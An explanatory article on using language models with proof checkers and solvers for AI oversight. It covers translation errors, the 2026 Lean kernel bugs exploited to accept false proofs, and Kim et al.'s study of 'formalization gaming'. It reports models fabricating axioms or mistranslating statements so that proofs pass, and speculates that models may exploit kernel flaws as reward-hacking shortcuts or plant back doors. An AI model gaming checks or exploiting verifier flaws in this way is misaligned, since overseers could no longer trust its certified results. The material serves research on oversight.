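# Language models paired with logic engines: what machine-checked proofs do for the oversight of AI

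## How a learned model and a logic engine divide the work

Some AI systems pair a language model with a logic engine. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, translates a claim in ordinary words into a statement in an exact logical language. The logic engine, a program that draws conclusions only by fixed logical rules, then tries to prove or refute that statement. Logic engines include theorem provers, solvers (which look for values that meet a set of conditions) and planners (which look for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal). Mathematicians use such pairs to check new proofs, and engineers use them to check programs, plans and chatbot answers.

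The pairing matters for the oversight of AI because a model can produce a hundred pages of argument overnight, while an expert may need weeks to find the one bad step. If the model must also supply a proof that a small program can check, people don't have to search for the bad step, but they still have to confirm that the proof establishes the right claim.

### Statements, proofs and the programs that check them

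A formal statement is a claim in a language with exact rules for what counts as a sentence and what each sentence means. Translating words into a formal statement is called formalization, or autoformalization when a learned model does it. At the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) asked a language model to translate this statement into the language of Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. The model's version takes a function f from natural numbers to natural numbers, assumes that f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for all n, and gives False as the goal to prove. Proving it means deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a function exists, which is equivalent to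 proving that there is none, though a reader has to think for a moment to see this.

A proof is a finite list of steps, each of which is either an axiom (a statement the proof may use without justification) or a consequence of earlier steps by a rule of inference. The best-known rule takes "A" and "if A then B" and yields "B". A valid proof shows that its conclusion is true whenever its axioms are true, so it can reach a false conclusion if an axiom is false. Mathematicians mostly work from the same few axioms, but for a question about a hospital or a contract, the axioms are whatever facts and rules someone wrote down for that question. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, point out that a model doing this kind of work builds its axioms from scratch, with no library to constrain it.

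A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal statements and proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Its main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, so a new proof can cite a standard inequality instead of proving it again. The part that people have to trust, a proof checker called the kernel, is much smaller. It goes through a finished proof and accepts or rejects it. Lean also contains many programs that help to find proofs. A bug in one of these does no harm because, as the guide *Trust* explains, whatever they produce still has to pass the kernel.

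An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a set of logical and arithmetical conditions and decides whether they can all hold together. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* uses the example of a factory schedule in which each task starts only after the previous task of the same job has ended, no two tasks occupy one machine at the same time, and everything ends by a deadline. The solver returns start times that meet these conditions, or "unsatisfiable" if there are none. It can also prove that a claim follows from a set of assumptions. To do this, a user adds the negation of the claim to the assumptions and runs the solver. If the result is "unsatisfiable", the claim follows. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the conditions, those values are a counterexample. Most of the work with language models uses Z3, a solver from Microsoft.

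### Why nobody has to trust the finder

Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one, because the number of possibilities to search grows quickly. For example, a formula with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible choices of values, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. Checking whether one choice makes the formula true takes a single pass through the formula. Good solvers skip nearly all of the choices on practical problems, but no known method can do so on every problem. For first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. A program can still check any given proof step by step, and it always finishes.

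A proof's validity does not depend on whether it came from a professor, a lucky guess or a language model that often produces false statements.

Computer security had a working version of this idea in the 1990s. An operating system runs a stranger's program fastest inside its own protected memory, where a bad program can also do the most damage. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the system's owner publishes a safety policy that formally defines what foreign code may do. The stranger sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. If the proof passes the owner's check, the code runs without further supervision. If an attacker tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the code still obeys the policy. The owner has to trust the policy and the checker, but a naive version of the checker's core took only a couple of pages of code.

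Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds and was done once per program. Producing the proofs was harder. Necula and Lee automated this step for their filters but listed it among the most serious obstacles to wider use. Language models now do much of the work of producing proofs.

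The owner writes the policy in logic from the start, and the owner's machine derives from the incoming code the exact statement that the proof must establish. The stranger who supplies the code therefore has no say in what needs proving. A language model that formalizes a claim and then proves it has much more control, because it writes the statement as well as the proof.

Lean's official manual recommends something close to Necula's arrangement for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person writes a file with the theorem statements and leaves gaps for the proofs. The untrusted party fills the gaps. A tool named comparator then confirms that the statements in the completed file exactly match the originals, down to every definition they use. This works well when a trusted person can write the statements, but people often turn to a language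 model because none of them can, or because there are thousands to write.

### From words to logic and back

In full, the process runs as follows:

1. Someone makes a claim in words.
2. The language model writes a formal statement of the claim, together with the assumptions it rests on.
3. A prover, a solver or the model itself finds a proof or reaches a verdict.
4. A checker accepts or rejects the result. (With many solvers this step is missing, and people trust the solver directly.)
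5. A model or a fixed template reports the verdict in words.

The logic engine guarantees only the step from the formal statement and assumptions to the verdict. The designers of these systems acknowledge this limit. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes its reasoning as faithful provided that the model has formulated the problem correctly. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that an answer is correct relative to the conditions the model wrote down. Errors outside the guarantee fall into four categories: translation, assumptions, checker and report.

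A formal statement is faithful if it means what the original words meant, and a valid proof can rest on an unfaithful one. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* gives an example from software. Programs often search a sorted list by jumping to the middle, which they find by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. With ordinary integers, the result never falls outside the two ends, and a solver can prove it. But languages such as Java and C# store an integer in 32 binary digits, and in that arithmetic 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ comes out as −2³¹, so the computed middle can be a negative position, outside the list. The proof is correct for ordinary integers, but it doesn't apply to the program, which uses 32-bit ones. A solver working with the 32-bit rules finds the counterexample immediately, and tools of this type have found several such bugs in Microsoft's code.

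Assumptions can match their source and still be false, as when a hospital record has the wrong date of birth. They can also contradict each other, which is worse because every statement follows from a contradiction. For example, if a model writes both x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, no numbers meet both conditions, so any claim about x can be proved. A formal statement that is true for such a trivial reason is called vacuous. The solver in SatLM flags contradictory conditions, and Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which makes unusual ones easier to spot. Tools like these cannot detect factual errors in the source, such as the wrong date of birth.

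The checker is itself a program and can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers on one they fixed in July 2026. The usual defence is to use several independent checkers. Slides from Lean (2026) list separate kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, on the reasoning that a disagreement between them exposes a bug that one kernel alone would miss.

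Stating the solver's result in words can also introduce simple errors. In one puzzle from Logic-LM, the solver returns "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3", and the last stage of the system has to turn this into "the convertible is the oldest". That sentence is right only if 1 stands for the oldest, a convention set several steps earlier, when the puzzle was translated for the solver. If the last stage reads the numbers the other way round, it gives the user a false answer even though the solver's result was correct.

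### A drug rule, translated twice

A hospital has a rule that no child under 12 gets a certain drug unless a doctor signs. Ana is nine, and a doctor has signed. Someone asks whether it follows that Ana gets the drug.

The correct translation makes the signature *necessary*:

> For every patient x: if x is under 12 and x gets the drug, then a doctor has signed for x.

A tempting wrong translation makes it *sufficient*:

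> For every patient x: if x is under 12 and a doctor has signed for x, then x gets the drug.

This mistake is easy to make because, in conversation, "no dessert unless you finish your vegetables" usually implies that you will get dessert if you finish them, and English has no separate word for "unless" without that implication. Kim and colleagues list the mistake in their catalogue of formalization errors as "wrong direction", meaning "if Q then P" in place of "if P then Q".

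With the wrong translation, a proof that Ana gets the drug goes like this:

1. Ana is nine. (From the record.)
2. Nine is less than 12. (Arithmetic.)
3. So Ana is under 12. (From 1 and 2.)
4. A doctor has signed for Ana. (From the record.)
5. If Ana is under 12 and a doctor has signed for Ana, then Ana gets the drug. (The rule, applied to Ana.)
6. Ana gets the drug. (From 3, 4 and 5.)

Every step is valid, so any proof checker will accept the proof. An SMT solver reaches the same conclusion by finding that the wrong rule, the two facts and "Ana does not get the drug" are jointly unsatisfiable.

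Under the correct translation, the claim that Ana gets the drug does not follow. The statement "Ana does not get the drug" is consistent with the correct rule and the same facts. The solver shows this with a counterexample in which a nine-year-old has a signature but still does not get the drug. For example, she might be allergic to it, since the signature removes only one obstacle. The rule and the facts do not imply that she is denied the drug either, so they leave the question open.

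The wrong translation causes a second problem that is easier to overlook. Ben is also nine, and no doctor has signed. The rule exists to keep the drug from children like him.

| Question | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 9, signature: does it follow that she gets the drug? | No | Yes, with a valid proof |
| Ben, 9, no signature: does it follow that he does not get the drug? | Yes, with a valid proof | No |
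| An adult of 30, no signature: does it follow that the adult gets the drug? | No | No |

The bottom row shows that testing a translation on a few cases can miss an error. Someone who tried only adults would see identical verdicts and conclude that the translation was correct. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, in which an incorrect encoding returns the same verdict as the correct one, and shows that the verdict alone cannot then distinguish them. Checking for contradictions does not help either, because both versions of the rule are consistent with the facts. Finding the error requires comparing the formula with the English sentence.

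### Adding up the chances of error

A simple bound ties the four weak points together. The chance that a claim is false and the system nevertheless reports it as proved is at most

The total adds the chances of an unfaithful formal statement, a false assumption, a checker error, and a misreported verdict.

"Unfaithful" here means that either the claim or an assumption was mistranslated. The drug rule therefore belongs on the first line, and the wrong date of birth belongs on the second.

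To see why the bound holds, suppose that the user reads "proved" and none of the four faults has occurred. The report matches the verdict, so the checker accepted a proof. The checker made no error, so the proof is valid. The assumptions are true, so the formal statement is true. The statement is faithful to the claim, so the claim is true. A false claim can therefore be reported as proved only if at least one fault has occurred, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the faults' separate chances, whether or not the faults are independent.

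Suppose, for illustration, that 5 translations in 100 are unfaithful, 1 set of assumptions in 100 contains a falsehood, the checker errs once in a million proofs, and 1 report in 1,000 misstates the verdict. The bound is the sum of these rates, about 6.1 per cent. Making the checker a thousand times more reliable leaves the bound at about 6.1 per cent, but halving the rate of unfaithful translations lowers it to about 3.6 per cent.

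The bound counts false "proofs" as a share of *all* claims that enter the system, but a user who sees the word "proved" cares about the share among claims with that label. If the system reports half of all claims as proved, up to 12.2 per cent of those could be false. The rate of bad translations also depends on how the model is used. If a system rewrites the formal statement each time a proof attempt fails and stops at the first success, each rewrite is another chance to produce a statement that is provable but unfaithful to the original claim.

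### How the approach began

People had formalized mathematics by hand for decades before language models could help. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years by Hales's count. In 2022, Wu and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could do some of this translation without being trained for it. One model translated 38 of 150 competition problems perfectly into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. In the other translations, the researchers counted 46 failures to match a phrase to the right definition or concept, with "the greatest possible value" a typical example. They counted only 20 errors of syntax or type, which a proof assistant rejects automatically. Wu and colleagues then trained a theorem-proving model on proofs of the machine-translated statements, imperfect ones included, and its success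 rate on a standard benchmark rose from 29.6 to 35.2 per cent. Whether a statement is faithful to the original problem hardly matters for training, as long as it has a proof, but it matters more than anything else for oversight.

In 2023, three systems extended the idea from mathematics to everyday reasoning. Logic-LM picks one of four logic engines to suit the type of problem and sends the engine's error messages back to the model for another try. SatLM has the model write down only a problem's conditions and leaves all the reasoning to Z3. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate each problem into first-order logic ten times, runs a theorem prover on every version and takes a majority vote. All three beat step-by-step reasoning in words on most of their tests, but Olausson, Gu and colleagues note that any information lost in translation can lead the prover to a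 wrong conclusion.

AI has since become far better at finding proofs. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that AI had written in 11 days. The translation problem remains much the same. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes autoformalization more as a specification task than as a change of notation, and warns that a proof assistant can accept a formal statement that mistranslates its source.

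### What a proof saves the overseer

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents formal methods as a form of scalable oversight, meaning techniques that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check line by line. Whether a particular proof serves that purpose depends on its oversight leverage, which is how much human checking it saves for the same degree of assurance. One can think of it as the hours people would need to reach a given confidence without the proof, divided by the hours they need with it. Checking with the proof always takes some time, because people still have to read the formal statement, the definitions behind it and the assumptions, and compare them with what someone meant.

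Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the ideal case for a machine-checked proof. The statement fits on one line and uses only school arithmetic, so a person can spend a few minutes reading it instead of checking 13 million lines of proof. The question about Ana is near the opposite extreme. Its proof has six steps, and comparing the formal rule with the English sentence takes more care than answering the question directly, so the proof saves no work for a single patient. It can save work for ten thousand patients, because the hospital has to check the translation of the rule only once, much as Necula's system checks a program once and then runs it many times. The hospital still has to check the facts about each patient.

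Most claims that an overseer of AI would like to settle fall between the Fermat and hospital examples, with longer statements than Fermat's and less tidy rules than the hospital's. It is an open question whether machine-checked proofs of such claims substantially help people oversee AI systems, or mainly require them to trust the translation into formal logic instead of the argument.

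## The 2026 bugs in Lean's proof checker

Until July 2026, the checker looked like the safest of the four places where a false claim can go undetected. That month, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof about one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no exception. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with the help of AI, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. The file left no gaps in the proof, and it was accepted by both the kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean.

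Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes what happened next in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan cut Kumar's file down to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. The problem therefore had nothing to do with Collatz. Because every statement follows from a contradiction, the same trick could prove anything. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and a corrected version came out the same day.

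According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a blog post about a bet on Lean's reliability, Kumar used the bug to publicize a new company that relies on a different checker. The post adds that anyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's model Claude, could find the cheat.

### How two checkers accepted the same proof

The kernel's mistake was in handling definitions of new kinds of data. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by a shorter list. Some definitions nest one kind of data inside another, such as a family tree defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler form, and in certain cases the conversion dropped a piece that the kernel had never properly checked. A proof could therefore contain a meaningless expression in that piece without the kernel detecting it.

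The part of Lean that reads ordinary source files does check that piece, and would have rejected the definition. Kumar's file bypassed this check by metaprogramming, using code to build Lean's internal objects directly and send them to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory. The kernel is the only safeguard against accepting a bad proof, so it has to reject bad definitions without help.

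Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, did check the piece that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying a name in one type of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests another explanation, that models have recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

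Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs did not stop the false proof either, because its comparator tool relies on a kernel to check proofs. In its release notes for 28 July, Lean (2026) acknowledged that the exploit worked even with comparator and urged anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

### The bug hunt

Kumar's was the second such bug in a week. Lean (2026) had released a fix on 22 July for a different one, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect comparator.

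After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI went through the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes, which led to six fixes. The notes for the 10 August release (Lean, 2026) class three of the six as soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a false statement, and a fourth as a possible soundness bug. Only one of the six could get past comparator. More fixes followed on 21 August, and de Moura published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt, on 24 August.

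| Fix released | Flaw in the official kernel or its surroundings | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Skipped a check in some nested definitions | Old version accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug |
| 10 August | Six mistakes that OpenAI's AI system found | Caught all six |
| 21 August | Reused earlier comparisons in a way that made results depend on their order | Caught both false proofs |
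| 21 August | Sometimes misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | Accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | Let a memory counter overflow, which could corrupt the kernel's data | Not affected |

OpenAI's internal models wrote working exploits for both logical errors in the August release. The notes from Lean (2026) also describe a problem outside the kernel's own code. The kernel relied on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and older versions of GMP could give wrong results in rare cases. Even a small kernel depends on a compiler, a memory manager and an arithmetic library, and an error in any of them can make it accept a false proof.

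A false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how quickly the amount of software a proof relies on can grow. Lean lets a proof settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel work through it. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a function for cutting up text whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits used the two answers to derive a contradiction, and from that Fermat's theorem. The kernel had no bug, and Lean's list of axioms for the proof contained an extra entry showing that the proof trusted the compiler. That entry gave readers good reason to reject the proof, but they would have missed it if they looked only at the check mark in the editor.

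### What a small checker and a second checker contribute

Every proof has to pass the kernel, so a small kernel gives people far less code to examine than Mathlib's 2.5 million lines or Lean's proof-finding tools. When the kernel fails, the developers can repair one program instead of thousands of proofs.

But a small program can still do complicated work. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle builds recursive data and functions out of a few basic axioms, using constructions outside its kernel. These constructions are tedious to get working, but a mistake in one cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks the result like any other proof. Lean builds nested definitions into its kernel, so a mistake there can make the system unsound. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness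 bugs too, and recommends two simpler systems, HOL Light and HOL4, to people who care most about soundness.

A second checker is useful because it can reject bad proofs that the first accepts. Suppose two checkers each accept one bad proof in a million. If their mistakes are unrelated and the bad proofs arise by accident, about one bad proof in a trillion will pass both checkers.

Shared code undermines this calculation. Lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, copied its handling of nested definitions from the official kernel, so it also had the July bug. Separately written checkers can also accept the same false proof. The one that exploited the August error about propositions also passed nanoda, although the developers believe that lean4lean does not have that error.

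The calculation also fails if whoever supplies the proof is looking for flaws instead of submitting bad proofs at random. Such a prover needs only one flaw in each checker and one proof that exploits both, and Kumar's file shows that this is possible even when the two flaws are unrelated. A language model can come to exploit flaws without a human attacker directing it. Companies train models by rewarding them when Lean accepts their proofs, so a bug in the kernel offers a shortcut to the reward. Max, one of the two parties to the bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, expects models to take such shortcuts. Max also thinks it unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their kernel bugs in a deliberate search or came across some of them while cheating in training.

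Paulson doubts that second checkers are worthwhile and, as of 30 July, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The results from August weaken that objection, since nanoda rejected several false proofs that the official kernel would have accepted. However, researchers had built those exploits as tests, and nobody had relied on them as theorems.

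### A checker with its own proof

On 15 October, de Moura announced that Lean now included a command, "lake check", that exports a finished project and checks it again inside a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the project's code away from the rest of the computer. In its strictest mode, "paranoid", the command also runs four other checkers (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. The normal kernel might instead return a wrong answer without warning.

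Con-leche is the most unusual of the four. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote it in Lean and also wrote a formal proof that it is consistent, with Breitner supervising closely. "Consistent" here means that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which interprets each type in Lean as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. Proofs are objects too, so a proof of a statement becomes a member of the set that stands for the statement. False has no proofs, so it corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

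This theorem rules out programming mistakes in the checker, including both the July bug and the August error about propositions. It does not show that con-leche accepts the proofs it should, since a program that rejected everything would also be consistent. There is practical evidence that con-leche accepts valid proofs, because it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. It also executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

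Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses a different danger, that of a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche's source code into a running program. Such a bug could make the program wrong even if the source code is correct. Breitner used AI to make the translation, then used a verification tool named Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same checking procedure. The two programs go through different compilers, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

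These extra checks do not yet work for the largest proofs, which are also too long for anyone to check by reading. De Moura writes that the current method for outside checkers does not scale to Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, or to a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem that has more than 50 million lines.

### Where the checking ends

The official Lean kernel checks the consistency proof. If that kernel still has a bug, it could in principle have accepted an invalid proof about con-leche. Checking the proof with nanoda too would make an undetected error less likely, but the argument would then depend partly on nanoda.

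The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's rules are consistent must rely on something beyond those rules. Mathematicians have worked with set theory for over a century without finding a contradiction in its modern form, which is strong evidence that it is consistent but not proof.

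Someone also has to check the theorem's statement, confirming that the Lean definition of "has a model in set theory" means what a logician would mean. If Claude had written a definition that any collection of theorems satisfies, the consistency proof would be valid but worthless. Verifying the checker therefore also raises the problem of faithful translation, but only for a single theorem, which experts can read carefully because so much else depends on it.

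Some assumptions remain after con-leche, but they are narrower and better tested than "the kernel has no bugs", and a failure in one of them would often show up as a disagreement between checkers.

### Hales on Lean's reliability

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, distinguishes the theory behind Lean from the software. The theory is a form of type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1903 in response to a paradox he had found two years earlier. The paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Set theory avoids the paradox with axioms that never produce such a set, while type theory makes it a grammatical error to write one down. To reassure mathematicians used to set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate standard set theory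 into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory extended with axioms about very large sets. On this account, a mathematician who already trusts set theory has to accept little more to trust Lean's theory.

Hales is more worried about the software and AI's growing part in maintaining it. A Chinese article on the essay, 虎嗅网's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), reports that Hales asks how anyone could show that AI, which has already scanned Lean's kernel for bugs, did not leave a hidden flaw or even a back door in the process. According to the article, Hales questions whether mathematicians would still have a firm enough basis to judge the whole chain of verification, but does not dispute the promise of AI-written formal proofs.

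Six days after Hales published the essay, de Moura announced con-leche, which answers part of the question. If an AI had planted a flaw in the official kernel, a false theorem that used the flaw would still have to get past con-leche, which has a consistency proof. But Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, and the official kernel checked the proof. A back door would therefore have to involve systems from two competing companies, or a single flaw in the official kernel that the consistency proof also exploited. Both seem far-fetched at present, but they would seem less so if people stopped reading the definitions the consistency theorem depends on.

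### Kernel bugs beside wrong translations

No one has measured how often a kernel bug lets a false theorem through by accident. Every false proof described above contains something built to exploit a flaw. Neither de Moura's account of the July bug nor the lists of kernel fixes mention a real theorem that anyone had to withdraw because of a kernel bug.

Mismatches between words and formal statements are far more common. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, reports that in around 38 of these, or about 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, so these were not errors, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have believed more than the code proved.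 The website Artificial Wasteland, in *The Footprint Moved*, found the same problem on a smaller scale when it audited its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its Lean files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. More kernels would not have caught any of these mismatches, because the proofs were valid.

One correction to the kernel protects everyone who installs it, and rechecking old proofs takes only computer time. A wrong translation, by contrast, affects a single theorem, and someone has to find it by reading. The mathematician Tao warns that a subtle error in the statement can let a claim be proved on a technicality, particularly when AI wrote the statement as well as the proof.

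For an honest prover, then, the translation is a much larger risk than a flaw in the checker. But when a person writes the formal statement and a possibly dishonest AI supplies the proof, the AI can't choose a convenient statement, so its best way to cheat is to exploit a flaw in the checker. A serious flaw would let it "prove" even a statement that people had read carefully.

The bet is about whether cheating of this kind would go unnoticed. Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof will pass comparator and occupy at least two experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours before anyone finds that it is flawed. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice quickly. Exploits tend to be brittle, so examining the proof in another way exposes them. For instance, Lean immediately rejects the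 bad definition from the Collatz file when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Thomas worries more about a small exploit somewhere in a hundred million lines of generated code. A proof also counts in Max's favour if its formal statement is subtly wrong, and Thomas admits to having given little attention to mistakes in the statements that people trust.

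## Answering questions in English by translating them into logic

Translation errors are easiest to study on short problems in everyday English, where a person can compare every formula with the sentence it translates. The system receives a few premises and a conclusion, and must answer True if the conclusion follows from the premises, False if its negation follows, and Uncertain if neither does.

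In an example that Kim and colleagues showed to their models, the premises are that the cat is blue and that anyone blue is nice, and the question is whether the cat is nice. The model declares an object named Cat and two properties, Blue and Nice, in Lean. It then writes axioms stating that Cat is Blue and that every Blue object is Nice. The theorem to prove is that Cat is Nice. The proof applies the rule about blue objects to Cat, the kernel accepts it, and the system answers True.

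If the question were whether the cat is red, the right answer would be Uncertain. But a model could still "prove" that the cat is red by adding that claim as an axiom, because Lean doesn't require axioms to be justified. Lean's command for listing axioms is little help here, because the premises are also axioms and the list doesn't distinguish them from invented ones.

Lean certifies only the answers True and False. "Uncertain" means that the model found no proof of either, which may be because none exists or because the model stopped searching too early.

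### Building a vocabulary from nothing

Mathlib has no definition of "nice", so the model has to invent its own vocabulary for each problem. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of this kind of translation, show how much freedom that leaves. They translate "Every student passed some exam" in three ways:

- For every student there is an exam that the student passed.
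- Every student has the property PassedSomeExam.
- For every student there is an exam in which the student got a sufficient grade.

All three translations can be correct, but the version with a single property cannot express which exam a student passed, and only the version with grades can be combined with another premise about grades. The choice of vocabulary therefore limits what a prover can conclude.

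The prover would return the same results if the model renamed Passed to P1, so only a human reader's understanding connects the symbol with passing an exam. Brunello and colleagues found no study that directly measures how good a model's vocabulary is. Most researchers instead check whether the final answer is right, but wrong formulas can also produce a right answer.

### Errors that make a proof possible

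Many translation errors make a proof fail, which at least shows that something is wrong. Kim and colleagues were interested in the opposite case. They use the term *formalization gaming* for errors that allow a proof to go through when a faithful translation would not have. The definition depends only on the result, so it doesn't require that the model intended to cheat. Their catalogue has four groups of errors:

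| Kind of error | Example from the cat problem |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "Everyone nice is blue" in place of "everyone blue is nice" |
| Fabrication | An axiom that no premise supports, such as the conclusion itself |
| Omission | "Everyone is nice" in place of "everyone blue is nice" |
| Contradiction | Axioms that the cat is blue and that it isn't |

Mistranslation takes the most forms, including wrong quantifiers ("some" instead of "all"), swapped arguments ("Ann loves Bob" instead of "Bob loves Ann") and wrong predicates ("loves" instead of "likes").

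### Pressing models to force a proof

Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 303 problems. They took 203 from FOLIO, a benchmark of short stories with conclusions that experts labelled True, False or Uncertain. The other 100 came from Multi-LogiEval, whose yes-or-no questions take three to five steps of reasoning. Each model was run on every problem three times in each condition. When Lean rejected a file, the model received the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts.

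In the one-pass design, the model writes the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. This was hardly feasible a few years earlier, when GPT-4 managed a proof only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. Systems such as LINC therefore left the proving to a separate program. Kim and colleagues tested the one-pass design under three conditions. In the baseline, the model chose its own answer. In the "directed" condition, it had to prove a given answer or report failure, and it attempted each problem twice, once with True as the target and once with False. The "nudged" condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and removed the worked example in which a model reports failure.

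A model that games formalization under pressure can be expected to report failure less often than it should. On FOLIO, 131 of the 203 conclusions are not True, so a model that judged every conclusion correctly would report failure on 64.5 per cent of them. GPT-5 reported failure on 65.7 per cent when directed and 61.7 per cent when nudged. The hint made a difference of only four points, and most of the proofs GPT-5 produced were for conclusions labelled True.

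In the baseline, Lean accepted 95 to 99 per cent of the files, and the models' precision, the share of their True and False answers that were right, was 94 to 98 per cent. Precision is more informative than acceptance, because Lean also accepts a file that declares some axioms and proves nothing. It stayed at 86 per cent or above in every pressured condition. Kim and colleagues conclude that neither model systematically gamed formalization in one pass.

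Pressure did have some effect. Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the formalizations behind 124 wrong answers from the one-pass conditions. It judged 12 of 75 (16 per cent) unfaithful in the baseline and directed conditions, and 17 of 49 (about 35 per cent) in the nudged condition. The most common fault was adding common knowledge that the premises did not contain.

The judge called the formalization faithful in the other 95 cases. But a valid proof from faithfully translated premises can't give a wrong answer, so each of those cases must involve either a fault in the benchmark or an error the judge missed.

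Both kinds of fault exist. In one FOLIO story, James works in the lab according to one premise and doesn't according to the next, so any conclusion follows from a faithful translation. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems in three stories and excluded them from parts of their analysis. Two months later, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reported many more in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, after checking by hand the section of FOLIO from which Kim and colleagues drew their problems. They corrected 17 answer labels, about 8.4 per cent of the total, and judged 42.5 per cent of the benchmark's reference formulas to be wrong. When they ran Z3 on the original formulas, its verdict differed from the label 18 per cent of the time. Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong were therefore probably right.

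The judge's misses have the opposite effect, because they hide unfaithful formalizations. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its decisions by hand, they found six errors that it had overlooked. In one problem, the conclusion concerns "a design by Max", meaning one that Max made, but DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max *adores*. It included this reading in its visible reasoning and concluded Uncertain there, but then gave True as its final answer, when the label was False.

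### Separating translation from proof

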